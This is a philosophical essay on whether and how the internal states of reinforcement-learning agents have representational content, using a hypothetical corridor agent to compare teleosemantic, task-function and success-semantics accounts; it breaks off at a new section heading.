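# What the Internal States of Reinforcement-Learning Agents Represent: Content and World Models

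## Reinforcement-learning agents and the question of what their states are about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is called its environment. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward, sometimes long after the action that earned it. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and StarCraft, and they now also use it in training language models.

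A trained agent has internal states, such as the activity of units in a neural network, which researchers tend to describe as being about something. They might say that one unit represents a wall, or that a pattern of activity encodes the goal or amounts to a plan. Such descriptions might be literally true or just convenient, and it is not obvious how to decide which. Philosophers have puzzled over aboutness in thought and language since Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. Reinforcement-learning agents are an unusual case because researchers can inspect every number inside the system and still not settle whether its states are about anything.

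In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs also have consequences for the system itself. In supervised learning, the other common method, a person supplies the correct answer for each training example. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this difference justifies calling reinforcement-learning systems agents. Both methods produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what the output is good for bringing about.

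### How the agent works

In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent has an internal state zₜ at time t. Its policy π maps that state to an action: aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment then returns an observation oₜ₊₁. The update function SU computes the next internal state from the current one, the action and the new observation: zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). Some policies also take a goal as input, so that one agent can do several tasks.

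The environment has a state of its own, wₜ, and the agent may see only part of it. For example, a robot in a kitchen sees the front of a closed cupboard and has to remember what it saw inside earlier. The transition function, p(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state of the environment, given its present state and the agent's action, aₜ.

"State" can refer to something inside the agent or something outside it. Textbooks often assume that the observation reveals everything about the environment, and Murphy points out that a single letter then stands for the observation, the environment's state and the agent's internal state. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves no room for the philosophical question, since an internal state that equals the environment's state by stipulation cannot be wrong about it. The assumption seldom holds for real agents. Zhu (2026), in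 *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the two kinds of state and adds that they need not correspond one to one. An agent's internal state may approximate a probability distribution over possible states of the environment, or it may keep only what helps in choosing actions.

Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many agents do this by estimating value, the reward to expect from a state or an action onwards. Because value includes later rewards, the square next to the exit of a maze may give no reward and still have a high value. Suppose an agent estimates the value of an action at 0.50, takes the action, and ends the episode with a reward of 1. A common learning rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the result, so with a fraction of one tenth, it rises to 0.55. If the episode continues, the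 rule instead moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Over many episodes, a distant reward thereby raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it. Other methods adjust the policy directly, without estimating value, by making actions more probable when good results follow them.

None of this requires the agent to predict what its environment will do next. A model-free agent learns a policy or value estimates straight from experience, without an explicit model of the environment. A model-based agent has such a model, either supplied by its designers or learned, and can try out actions in it before taking them in the world. A model-free chess player would have a trained feel for good positions, and a model-based player would also work out what happens after a given move. These labels describe how engineers built the agent and leave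 open what training has produced inside it.

What counts as an internal state therefore depends on the kind of agent. In a very small problem, the internal states may be the entries of a value table, one for each pairing of a state with an action. In most modern agents they are activations, the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes a particular input. The weights, which fix how units affect one another, stay the same from input to input once training is over. A recurrent network also carries activations from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. A model-based agent also has the states of its learned model, including some that stand for futures that never happen.

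Many current language-model agents are also reinforcement-learning agents. According to Zhu, they first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text, and then undergo fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that pre-training and tuning have different objectives, which makes it harder to say what task a given state serves.

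### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) starts from the fact that a written sentence is a physical thing, ink on paper, and is also true or false. Philosophers call the physical or computational state that represents something the vehicle, and what it is about the content. A vehicle might be a unit, a direction in the space of activations, or a table entry. Descriptive content, such as "the door is open", is correct when the world is as described. Directive content, such as "open the door", is satisfied when someone or something carries it out.

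Machine-learning researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces much confusion to this habit. "The wall feature" may mean a pattern of activity in the network or the wall in the maze. The two meanings lead to different research questions: which properties of the maze a network encodes, and which part of the network encodes a given property.

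Content is supposed to explain how a network's internal organisation enables it to perform an external task. Shea grants that a full causal account of the network needs only weights, activations and arithmetic, but on his view this account leaves out the network's connection to the things it is dealing with. The account would be just as accurate if someone plugged the same network into a different environment. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses an example of Shea's to show what content adds. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. An account in terms of muscles and neurons differs for every route, whereas "it represents where the feeder is" covers all of them.

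Everyday usage in machine learning does not meet the standard set by that explanatory work. Harding notes that any intermediate activation counts as a "representation" in this usage, and Yetman complains that so broad a term no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. Philosophers commonly ask for more, and Harding groups their requirements into three: the state must carry information about the thing represented, the system must use that information in performing its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent, that is, to occur with a content that does not fit the situation.

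Information in this sense is only statistical dependence, which is everywhere. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) remark in *Use and usability* that if this were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their level of excitement. Requiring that the information be used rules out many such cases. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze. Its brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls that has no bearing on the search. It may also carry helpful information in a form that other parts of the brain could easily read but don't. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish "usable" information from "used" information, and only an effect on later processing or behaviour shows that information is used.

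Unlike the other requirements, the requirement that a state can be in error cannot be met by correlation, however strong. According to the encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet, and Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a face-responsive region of the brain reacts to outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by correlation alone, the region reliably represents "face or face-like object" and has made no mistake. Calling the reaction an error requires a reason to say that its content is "face", which the correlation does not provide. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

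Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which requires the possibility of error. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surroundings do not upset it, even if it is unsuccessful. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down will consistently get lost, and Yetman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they have no map. The example shows that something can still be a representation when it is used badly. It is less helpful for determining when the map itself is wrong, which still requires some account of the map's content.

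### Several things called a world model

Many disputes about what agents represent concern whether an agent has a "world model". Zhu finds the term surprisingly ambiguous. People apply it to models that predict the effects of actions, to video generators and to learned simulators, and some would say that even a policy implicitly contains one. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a state encodes with how that content came to be there.

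A state representation encodes how the environment is now, such as where the agent stands and which doors are open. A transition model encodes how the environment will change given an action, for instance that a door will swing open if pushed. An agent can have a state representation without a transition model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately define "world model" to cover only state representations and leave the effects of actions to later work. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network receives camera images and internally tracks the robot's place on a floor plan. The definition doesn't require the network to predict where the robot would end up if it turned left.

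Explicit and implicit world models differ in origin. Designers build an explicit model into the agent as a separate part, or build a place for one, so they know where to find it. An implicit model is information about the environment's dynamics that researchers can recover from an agent with no such part. Li and colleagues write that explicit models involve "no mystery", whereas identifying an implicit one takes evidence. Their review mentions reports of map-like structures in model-free agents trained to navigate, but even if these structures are maps, they represent the layout of a place more than the consequences of moving through it.

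A network can have a world model in one sense of the term but not in another. Li and colleagues point out that a network called a "world model" because it predicts what comes next does not necessarily contain a world model under their definition. A network can also contain one without being called a world model. Researchers using different senses may therefore disagree about the same agent. One decodes the agent's position from its activations and concludes that it has a world model, while another finds that it cannot anticipate how a newly blocked passage will affect its route and concludes that it has none. Both findings may be correct because they concern different abilities.

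### The corridor agent

A hypothetical agent illustrates the problem of content. It is a small neural network with no explicit world model, placed at a point in a corridor. It trains for 1,000 episodes, receiving a reward of 1 if it reaches food and 0 if it does not. Food lies to the right in 500 episodes, and a green door is visible in 480 of those and in 20 others. The corridor never contains another door or anything else green. After training, one hidden unit, H, is active exactly when the green door is visible, and its activity makes the agent go right.

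Over the training episodes, when H is active, the probability of food to the right is 480/500, or 0.96, and the probability of the green door is 1. H carries information and the agent uses it. Whether H is ever wrong depends on what it is about, and there are at least five candidates.

| Candidate content of H | Kind | When it would fail to fit | Failures in the 500 episodes with H active |
|---|---|---|---|
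| Green patch | Descriptive | Nothing green is in view | 0 |
| Door | Descriptive | No door is in view | 0 |
| Food to the right | Descriptive | No food lies to the right | 20 |
| High expected reward | Descriptive | Going right has poor prospects | 0 |
| "Go right" | Directive | The agent does not go right | 0 |

Whether H is correct in the 20 episodes with a door and no food depends on what it means. If H means food to the right, it misrepresents in all 20. If it means green patch or door, it is correct each time and the agent is unlucky. If it means high expected reward, it is also correct, because a 0.96 chance of food made going right a good choice even when there was none. If H is a directive to go right, it cannot be false, and the agent carried it out.

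Measuring the information does not settle what H represents. Food lies to the right in half the episodes, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its location before looking at H. Looking at H leaves about 0.24 bits, so H carries roughly 0.76 bits about the food. It carries a full bit about the door. Shea warns against assuming that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, a rule that would favour the door over the food here. An animal's internal state may correlate more closely with a pattern of shadow on the retina than with predators, and predators can still be the more plausible content. H also carries exactly as much information about the green patch as about the door, and no statistic from these 1,000 episodes could separate the two.

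This is the indeterminacy of content, where several candidate contents fit the same facts about a vehicle equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any serious theory must explain how a state can have one determinate content when it is statistically related to many things. On some theories, the content depends on how training shaped H, and on others it depends on the conditions under which going right succeeds.

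## Accounts that fix content by training history

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, understood on the model of biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so a thing can fail to perform its function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) compares representations with cats' whiskers, which cats have because whiskers helped their ancestors find their way around. On this view, a state misrepresents when it occurs in circumstances other than those it has the function of indicating.

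*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* lists several proposed sources of such functions besides evolution, including conditioning, other kinds of learning and the spread of cultural traits. Training might therefore give the corridor agent's unit H a function, and so a content. The main theories disagree about which part of the history matters.

### Dretske on recruitment by reward

Fred Dretske's theory suits reinforcement learning especially well, because reinforcement gives a state its function. Butlin illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, but at first this state has no special influence on what the bird does. The bird pecks at various things and finds that the red pellets taste good. This reward strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking, until the state causes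 the bird to peck. The connection formed because the state occurred when red pellets were there. In Dretske's terms, reinforcement has recruited the state to control behaviour, and the state now has the function of indicating red pellets and so represents them.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) explains that this idea was attractive because it lets what a state is about help explain what the bird does. The visual state is the triggering cause of each peck. The earlier correlation with red pellets is a structuring cause, which explains why this state leads to pecking at all.

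Dretske originally defined "indicate" strictly, so that a state R indicates a condition C only if the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels started pressing the buttons, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone was there.

Over the corridor agent's training, the probability given H was 1 for the green door and 0.96 for food to the right. By the strict definition, H indicated the door but not food. Reinforcement cannot have recruited H for indicating food if H did not indicate food, so H represents the door. The same argument supports a green patch equally well as the content of H, since its probability was also 1. H was therefore correct in the 20 episodes with a door and no food.

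This result is strange because food explains the recruitment. The connection between H and going right grew stronger because going right usually led to food when H was active. If the food had always been elsewhere, training would have weakened the connection. Someone who starts from the reward will therefore say that H has the function of indicating food. This is possible only if Dretske's definition allows correlations below 1. Both food and the door then qualify, and the theory no longer gives a basis for choosing between them.

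Buckner presents this as a dilemma. Under strict indication, a state has a determinate content, whatever it perfectly correlated with during recruitment, but it can then be wrong only in a different environment. Weaker indication allows mistakes during learning but leaves many candidate contents. The state that controls a bird's feeding might correlate to different degrees with "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck". Reinforcement depends only on how well each of these correlates with reward.

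Buckner argues against the strict definition partly because animals rarely get perfect signals of anything interesting and keep learning throughout their lives, so recruitment has no clear end. Lifelong learning is less of a problem for machines, because engineers often freeze an agent after training, meaning that they stop changing its weights, and this clearly separates learning from use. Imperfect signals are as much of a problem for machines as for animals, though, and the corridor agent never had a perfect signal of food. Buckner's own solution ties content to a system's ability to detect and correct its errors.

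*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a related problem that Dretske had noticed in certain ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that direct them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can direct them upward instead, which kills them. It is unclear whether their internal magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen is or correctly represent the local magnetic field. In 1986, Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Otherwise, the content might just be the list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning.

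A frozen agent learns no new cues, so its list of cues is complete when training stops. Suppose the corridor agent had learned to find food by a green door, a smell and a humming noise, and one unit responded to all three. The unit's training history would fit the content "food", but it would also fit "door, smell or hum". More varied training would rule out many simple alternatives, but not the full list of cues.

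### Millikan on use and Neander on causes

For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on how the state is used. Each state has a consumer, the part of the system that uses it to do some job. The content is the condition that had to hold, in the past, for the consumer to do its job by using the state. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on this account the state that triggers the tongue means "frog food".

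Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a general formula for theories of this type. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve end E responds to representation R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures B causes E. For the corridor agent, R is the activity of H, B is going right, and E is getting food. C is then food to the right, and H was wrong in 20 training episodes.

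The theory allows far more error than that. Papineau imagines monkeys that give their eagle alarm at the slightest pretext, so that most alarms are false. Looking up needlessly does little harm, whereas ignoring a real eagle could be fatal. The call still means "eagle", because looking up is useful only when an eagle is there. Similarly, suppose that food lay to the right in only 50 of the 500 episodes with a green door, and that going left never earned a reward. Going right would still be worthwhile, and H would still mean food to the right, even though it would be wrong nine times out of ten.

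Millikan's account gives states a fairly definite content and still leaves plenty of room for error, which Dretske's could not do. Critics reply that the content becomes too specific. Frogs benefited from snapping only when the food was free of disease and no crow was about to eat them, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow standing by". The corridor agent likewise got its reward only if nothing blocked the way. Millikan can exclude conditions that never vary, such as gravity, but this does not exclude infections and crows, which do vary.

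Karen Neander starts from the causes of a state instead. A sensory system has the function of responding to something if selection favoured it for doing so, and the resulting state represents that thing. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement. They have never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. For Neander, the frog's state therefore means "something small, dark and moving". The frog misrepresents if it has brain damage and snaps at its own leg, but not if it is healthy and snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet.

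H does not respond to food either, so on Neander's account it means something green or a green door. The account may also distinguish between these two, which the training statistics could not. Suppose that a green curtain activates H as strongly as the green door does, and a red door leaves it inactive. Then H is not sensitive to doors as such, so training cannot have favoured that sensitivity. Although the training episodes contained no green curtains, researchers can check what H responds to by testing the network.

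| Theory | Content of H | The 20 episodes with a door and no food | What an error would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | Green door or green patch | Correct | If the content is "door", a green curtain in a new environment |
| Dretske, weaker indication | Door, patch or food | Undecided | Undecided |
| Millikan | Food to the right | Wrong | Any of those 20 episodes |
| Neander | Something green, or a green door if H also responds to shape | Correct | Activity caused by a camera fault |

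Jerry Fodor argued that no appeal to selection could settle such disagreements. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on what caused survival. Hearts made noise whenever they pumped, but the noise did not help anyone survive. This reply rules out side effects, but it does not help when several things in one causal chain all contributed. For example, the green door activated H, H sent the agent right, going right led to food, food produced reward, and reward strengthened the connection. Neander's account takes the content from the start of this chain, and Millikan's takes it from further along.

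The choice between "green" and "food" may depend on what the content is supposed to explain. Neander argues that theories of vision need visible features, because a visual system has to register these before anything else. Similarly, "green" is more useful for explaining how the corridor network turns an image into a movement, but explaining why the network has a unit like H at all requires mentioning food. The training history supports both explanations, and it is not obvious that only one of the two should count as the content.

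### Whether gradient descent is the right kind of history

Philosophers developed these theories with animals in mind. Butlin notes that Dretske thought genuine artificial intelligence impossible because he believed nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Neural networks clearly learn, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce a measure of error called the loss. It is less clear whether this process resembles natural selection closely enough to confer functions.

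Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that training can play the role that natural selection plays in teleosemantics. Weight configurations that reduce the loss tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. The main difference, in their view, is that genetic mutations are random, whereas each weight update goes in the direction of lower loss. They consider this irrelevant to teleosemantics because both optimisation processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

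Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it adjusts one network instead of selecting among rivals. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights accordingly. This hardly weakens the case for functions, because the calculation gives a causal reason for every change, often a more exact one than biologists can give for a trait. The contrast with random mutation is also smaller in reinforcement learning than in the language-model training that Goldstein and Levinstein mainly discuss. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions partly at random, and those that earn reward become more probable. The corridor agent must have gone right by chance before it could learn to go right when it saw the door.

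Butlin also accepts that learning confers functions, and thinks this includes supervised learning. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin concludes that parts of AlexNet have functions but AlexNet as a whole has no goal, because its labels don't affect which picture comes next.

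In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and the learning process uses this by assigning credit for a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. The system comes to select actions because they contribute to reward over a whole episode, and Butlin argues that this is what it takes to have a goal.

By this standard, the corridor agent is a borderline case. If a single choice of direction ends the episode, the agent faces something close to a bandit problem, in which a system learns which option yields the most reward and its choices do not change what it faces next. Butlin denies that systems that solve such problems are generally agents. In that case, H would have a function, but the system would not have a goal. If the agent has to take several steps and what it sees depends on where it has gone, it can have a goal as well.

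Butlin discusses agency rather than content, but one of the examples matters for both. If we know how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves, we can use supervised learning to train a second network, a mimic, to behave the same way. The mimic might have a unit just like H. But in its training, going right counted as correct whenever the original agent had gone right, including in the 20 episodes without food, so its success never depended on food. Millikan's test would therefore give its unit a different content, something like "the original would go right here", even though the two networks behave identically. Neander's test would give both units the same content if they respond to the same things.

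When a language model has had more than one kind of training, it is unclear which kind determines the function of its states. Biology has a similar case in penguins, whose flippers descend from wings that evolved for flight. Some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's present function, so a flipper is not a defective wing. On this view, a state that formed because it helped to predict text, but later survived because it helped to earn reward, would have the later function. The case for a new function is weak, though, if reinforcement learning left the state alone instead of helping to maintain it.

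Training history also explains less about how representation begins. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics determines the content of states within a system already organised to use contents, and so cannot explain how such a system first arises. Dretske's bird had a visual state for red pellets before reward gave that state a function. A network usually starts with random weights, and training creates both H's sensitivity to the door and its influence on movement. There may be no particular episode in which H started to represent anything, but H can still have a content after 1,000 episodes. Butlin accepts a similarly gradual beginning for agency, which on that account develops as learning explains more of what the system does.

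### Shea's task functions

Shea also appeals to history but adds a requirement on the system's present behaviour. In *Functions for Representation* (2018), a chapter of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea defines a task function as an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. It is stabilised if having produced it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection, learning and the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival can each stabilise it. If the system was intentionally designed to produce the outcome, the outcome need not be stabilised.

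Shea's example is a mountain chickadee, a bird that hides food and comes back for it later. It finds the food from many starting points and in various hiding places. Getting food has kept this bird alive, reinforced its behaviour and helped its ancestors reproduce, but any one of these would have been enough to make getting food a task function. So a system without ancestors can have task functions through learning alone.

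Robustness excludes some systems that reach the same result every time. A ball that constantly shakes itself will get to the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but it shakes in the same way whatever its surroundings. By contrast, people who put on goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees miss what they reach for at first, then adjust over a series of attempts until they hit it again.

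Content also requires internal components whose relations to the environment help the system produce the outcome. Shea observes that robustness, stabilisation and such components tend to occur together in nature. Selection and learning favour outcomes that come about reliably, and tracking the environment is a good way to produce them. In a reply to critics, Shea adds that task functions determine which outputs count as successes, and therefore which outputs should be explained by correct representation.

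The corridor agent does poorly on robustness because it has one starting point, relies on one cue and never meets an obstacle. Shea might reasonably deny that H represents anything. If the agent could reach food from many places and find a way around blocked passages, reaching food would plausibly be a task function. A unit that tracked the food's direction would then help explain the agent's success, and its correlation with food would matter more than a stronger correlation with some landmark. Shea's account and Millikan's would both assign the content "food to the right", though Shea's would assign it only to the more capable agent.

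### When the reward is not what the designers intended

Suppose that the green door stands at the right-hand end of the corridor. The designers mean to reward the agent for finding food, but a programming mistake makes the reward depend on reaching the door. The agent now gets the reward in all 500 episodes, including the 20 with a door and no food. It learns the same behaviour as before, and H may be exactly the same.

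On Millikan's account, H now has a different content. Going right was rewarded whenever the door was on the right, with or without food, so H means that the door is to the right. H is correct in all 500 episodes, and the only mistake is in how the designers specified the reward. Neander's account still gives "something green" or "green door", because H has the same causes as before. On Shea's account, learning has stabilised reaching the door, while the designers intended the agent to reach food. Shea allows different stabilising processes to conflict, and an agent with a mis-specified reward could similarly have one task function from training and another from design.

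Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, which Paul Pietroski invented in 1992. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps its carriers away from them. Pietroski finds it obvious that the state means "red", since the kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory it means that there are fewer snorf in this direction, while on Neander's it means "red".

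Millikan's answer looks odd for the kimu, which may never have seen a snorf. It looks more natural for the corridor agent with the faulty reward, because the learning rule responds only to reward, and food plays no part in the calculation unless the designers have connected it to reward. If Millikan is right, two agents with identical weights can have states with different contents because of a single line of code in the program that trained them. A researcher could not find the difference by examining the finished networks alone and would also need the training record.

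### Swampman and copied weights

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to theories that make content depend on history. By coincidence, particles in a swamp form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate talks as Davidson would, and his friends notice no difference. But it has no history of selection or learning, so teleosemantics implies that its internal states are not about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

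Dretske tried to weaken the intuition about Swampman with another accident. A storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the part resembling a fuel gauge does not move with the level of fuel. The part is not broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are beside the point. A liquid that looked and tasted just like water would still not be water if it had a different chemical composition, and having content may depend on an equally hidden fact about a system's past. The intuition is harder to dismiss if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this already looks like content.

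Machines that share all their weights are common, but most are unlike Swampman, who by stipulation is not a copy of anyone. A copied network has its weights because those weights earned reward in the original. Biological functions are inherited in a similar way. For example, a chick's wings are for flying before it has ever flown. By this reasoning, the copy of H inherits H's function. Theories that rely on an individual's own learning have more difficulty with copies. Butlin's claims are about particular implementations and require the system itself to have learned, which a new copy strictly has not. But engineers routinely train a network on some machines and run it on others. A theory on which this removes all content would do little to explain the agents that people actually use.

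The true counterpart of Swampman is a network that gets the same weights by chance. If the corridor network had 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, a random generator would produce a given set once in 2^16,000 attempts, a number with more than 4,800 digits. The odds are better for very small networks, and random search, which generates many networks, tests them all and keeps the best, is a real if crude method. The network it keeps is in the finished product because of how it performed, so it has at least a brief history of selection. An identical network that nobody tested has no such history, so historical theories give content only to the selected one.

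According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea agrees that a new Swampman has no settled contents but thinks he would acquire them by interacting with his environment and learning from feedback. A chance network that continued to learn could acquire contents in the same way, but one with frozen weights would not, even if it performed well.

The AI researcher Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics puts less weight on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski proposes that the meaning of something is what it "has been optimized to reflect". Gradient descent optimised a language model, a human optimised gradient descent and evolution optimised the human, but Demski sees no need to include evolution in the theory. Demski also doesn't think it matters much whether a system's purposes are its own or derive from those of its makers, a distinction many philosophers consider essential.

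The proposal fits some of an agent's states better than others. Training typically adjusts a model-based agent's transition model by comparing its predictions with what happens, so it optimises the model to reflect the environment. H is a less clear case, because training optimised it for reward, and it reflects the door only to the extent that doing so helped the agent get reward.

Demski responds to Swampman by distinguishing two meanings of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimisation process produced it. It is structurally optimised if supposing that it serves a purpose is a good way to predict its features, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised, so if structural optimisation is enough for meaning, they can have meaning immediately. But drifting gas particles somewhere in the universe will at some moment spell out "1+1=2", and that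 will have meaning too. Requiring historical optimisation excludes the gas, but also Swampman's first thoughts. Demski regards this as a choice more than a dilemma, and points out that Swampman's brain would soon begin to optimise its own thoughts as he looked around, while the message in the gas would disperse.

James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the essay, objects that the structural option is no longer teleosemantics, because a system's history no longer determines its content. A reply below the essay suggests excluding the gas without relying on history, by requiring one mechanism that produces the state and another, the consumer, that uses it. Swampman has both mechanisms, and so would a chance duplicate of the corridor network. The reply concedes that several consumers might then explain the same state equally well.

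In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Cao proposes that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, rather than what it was selected to do in the past. For a neural network, the loss function takes the place of fitness, and gradient descent takes the place of differences in reproduction. A network at an optimum would tend to stay there if training continued, regardless of how it got there. Swampman and the chance network can therefore have functions from the start. Cao thinks this account is also closer to scientific practice, since neuroscientists describe representations without consulting evolutionary history.

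This requires saying which loss function applies. The answer is clear during training, but a frozen agent is no longer being trained on any loss function, and a network whose weights arose by chance never was. The corridor agent goes right when it sees the door, which is the best available policy whether reward depends on food or on the door. The same weights are optimal in both cases, so whether the content is "food" or "door" depends on something outside the network that determines what it is supposed to achieve.

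## Accounts that fix content by successful action and error correction

Success semantics identifies a state's content with the condition under which actions based on that state succeed. Unlike historical theories, it does not make content depend on how the state arose, so a network that got its weights by chance can have contents from the start, as long as something determines what counts as success for it.

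The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey proposed that any set of actions with this property could count as the belief that they are poisonous. Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs not expressed in words, but in 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. On Whyte's definition, when a belief and a desire together cause an action, the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire (quoted in Nanay 2012, *Success semantics*).

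Suppose the corridor agent has something like a desire for food. Together with this desire, H makes the agent go right, which succeeds if and only if food is there. According to success semantics, H therefore means that food is to the right. Millikan's account gives H the same meaning but relies on past episodes in which going right led to food, while success semantics needs only the present fact about when going right would succeed.

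### Other beliefs, obstacles and desires

A true belief does not guarantee success on its own. Someone who rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard will still not get them if they are wrong about where the cupboard is. The usual reply is to compare many actions that the belief helps to produce, each time alongside different beliefs, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The belief's content is whatever it contributes to the success of all these actions.

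The corridor agent supplies only one equation. When it goes right and finds no food, either H is false or the connection from H to going right embodies the false assumption that food always lies near green doors, and the failure looks the same in both cases. An agent with more goals could supply a second equation. Suppose its policy takes a goal as input, and H also makes it go right when the goal is to leave by the door. Success at that goal requires a door but not food, so "door" becomes the better candidate for what H contributes to both actions.

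Even an agent with only true beliefs can fail, for example because someone has locked the cupboard. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that this belief is false when the cupboard is locked. Nanay argues that if this extra belief is supposed to be necessary for motivation, it seems not to be, because people can act as long as they don't believe there is an obstacle, and they often try things they are unsure will work. If it is instead defined as whatever belief must be true, along with the others, to guarantee success, then it is trivially true that true beliefs lead to success.

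In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) considers the charge of triviality too quick, because comparing several actions could still reveal what each belief contributes. But the comparison may never finish. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling can cook pasta in it, which works only if the pasta isn't rotten. They can also use the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, which works even if the pasta is rotten, but not if the water contains a lot of salt. Comparing the two actions removes both conditions from the content of the belief. But very low air pressure would make both actions fail, and however many actions we add, there could be another obstacle common to all of them.

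This problem is worse for agents that can do little with a given state, such as the young children and animals that González de Prado Salas mentions. The corridor agent does only one thing with H, so by this method H means that food lies to the right, that the floor will hold, that no gate will close halfway along, and so on. Millikan's critics made a similar complaint about frogs and crows, and González de Prado Salas suspects that her theory and this one share the problem.

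Simon Blackburn's version doesn't guarantee success. It says that a state refers to a thing if, when actions based on the state succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. Failures caused by obstacles then don't count against the theory. But an explanation of success can mention different things depending on who is asking. González de Prado Salas observes that, to explain how a bird caught an insect, we might cite the insect's path or the state of the air. Similarly, to explain why the corridor agent reached the food, we might cite the food's location, the door's location or the lack of obstacles.

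The theory also depends on an account of what the agent desires, which threatens to make it circular. As Shojaeenejad (2017) explains in *Success Semantics*, the content of a belief depends on which desires it helps to fulfil, but the natural account of a desire is that it leads to actions that would fulfil it if the agent's beliefs were true. Whyte tried to avoid this circularity by starting with basic desires. Roughly, a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. But convincing fake chocolate would do this as well as real chocolate, so the desire would not be for chocolate. Shojaeenejad therefore starts with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and builds up to more complex desires and beliefs.

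Whyte's proposal seems to suit reinforcement learning, where reinforcement drives the learning. The fake chocolate case also has a counterpart here. If the corridor agent is rewarded when a sensor detects food, a plastic pellet that triggers the sensor reinforces going right just as well as food does. The agent's basic desire would then be for the sensor reading, and H would mean that going right will produce one. It is hard to say what a frozen agent's desire is for, because nothing reinforces its behaviour any more. We could appeal to what reinforced it during training, but the theory would then depend on history again.

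### Nanay's retreat to the immediate causes of action

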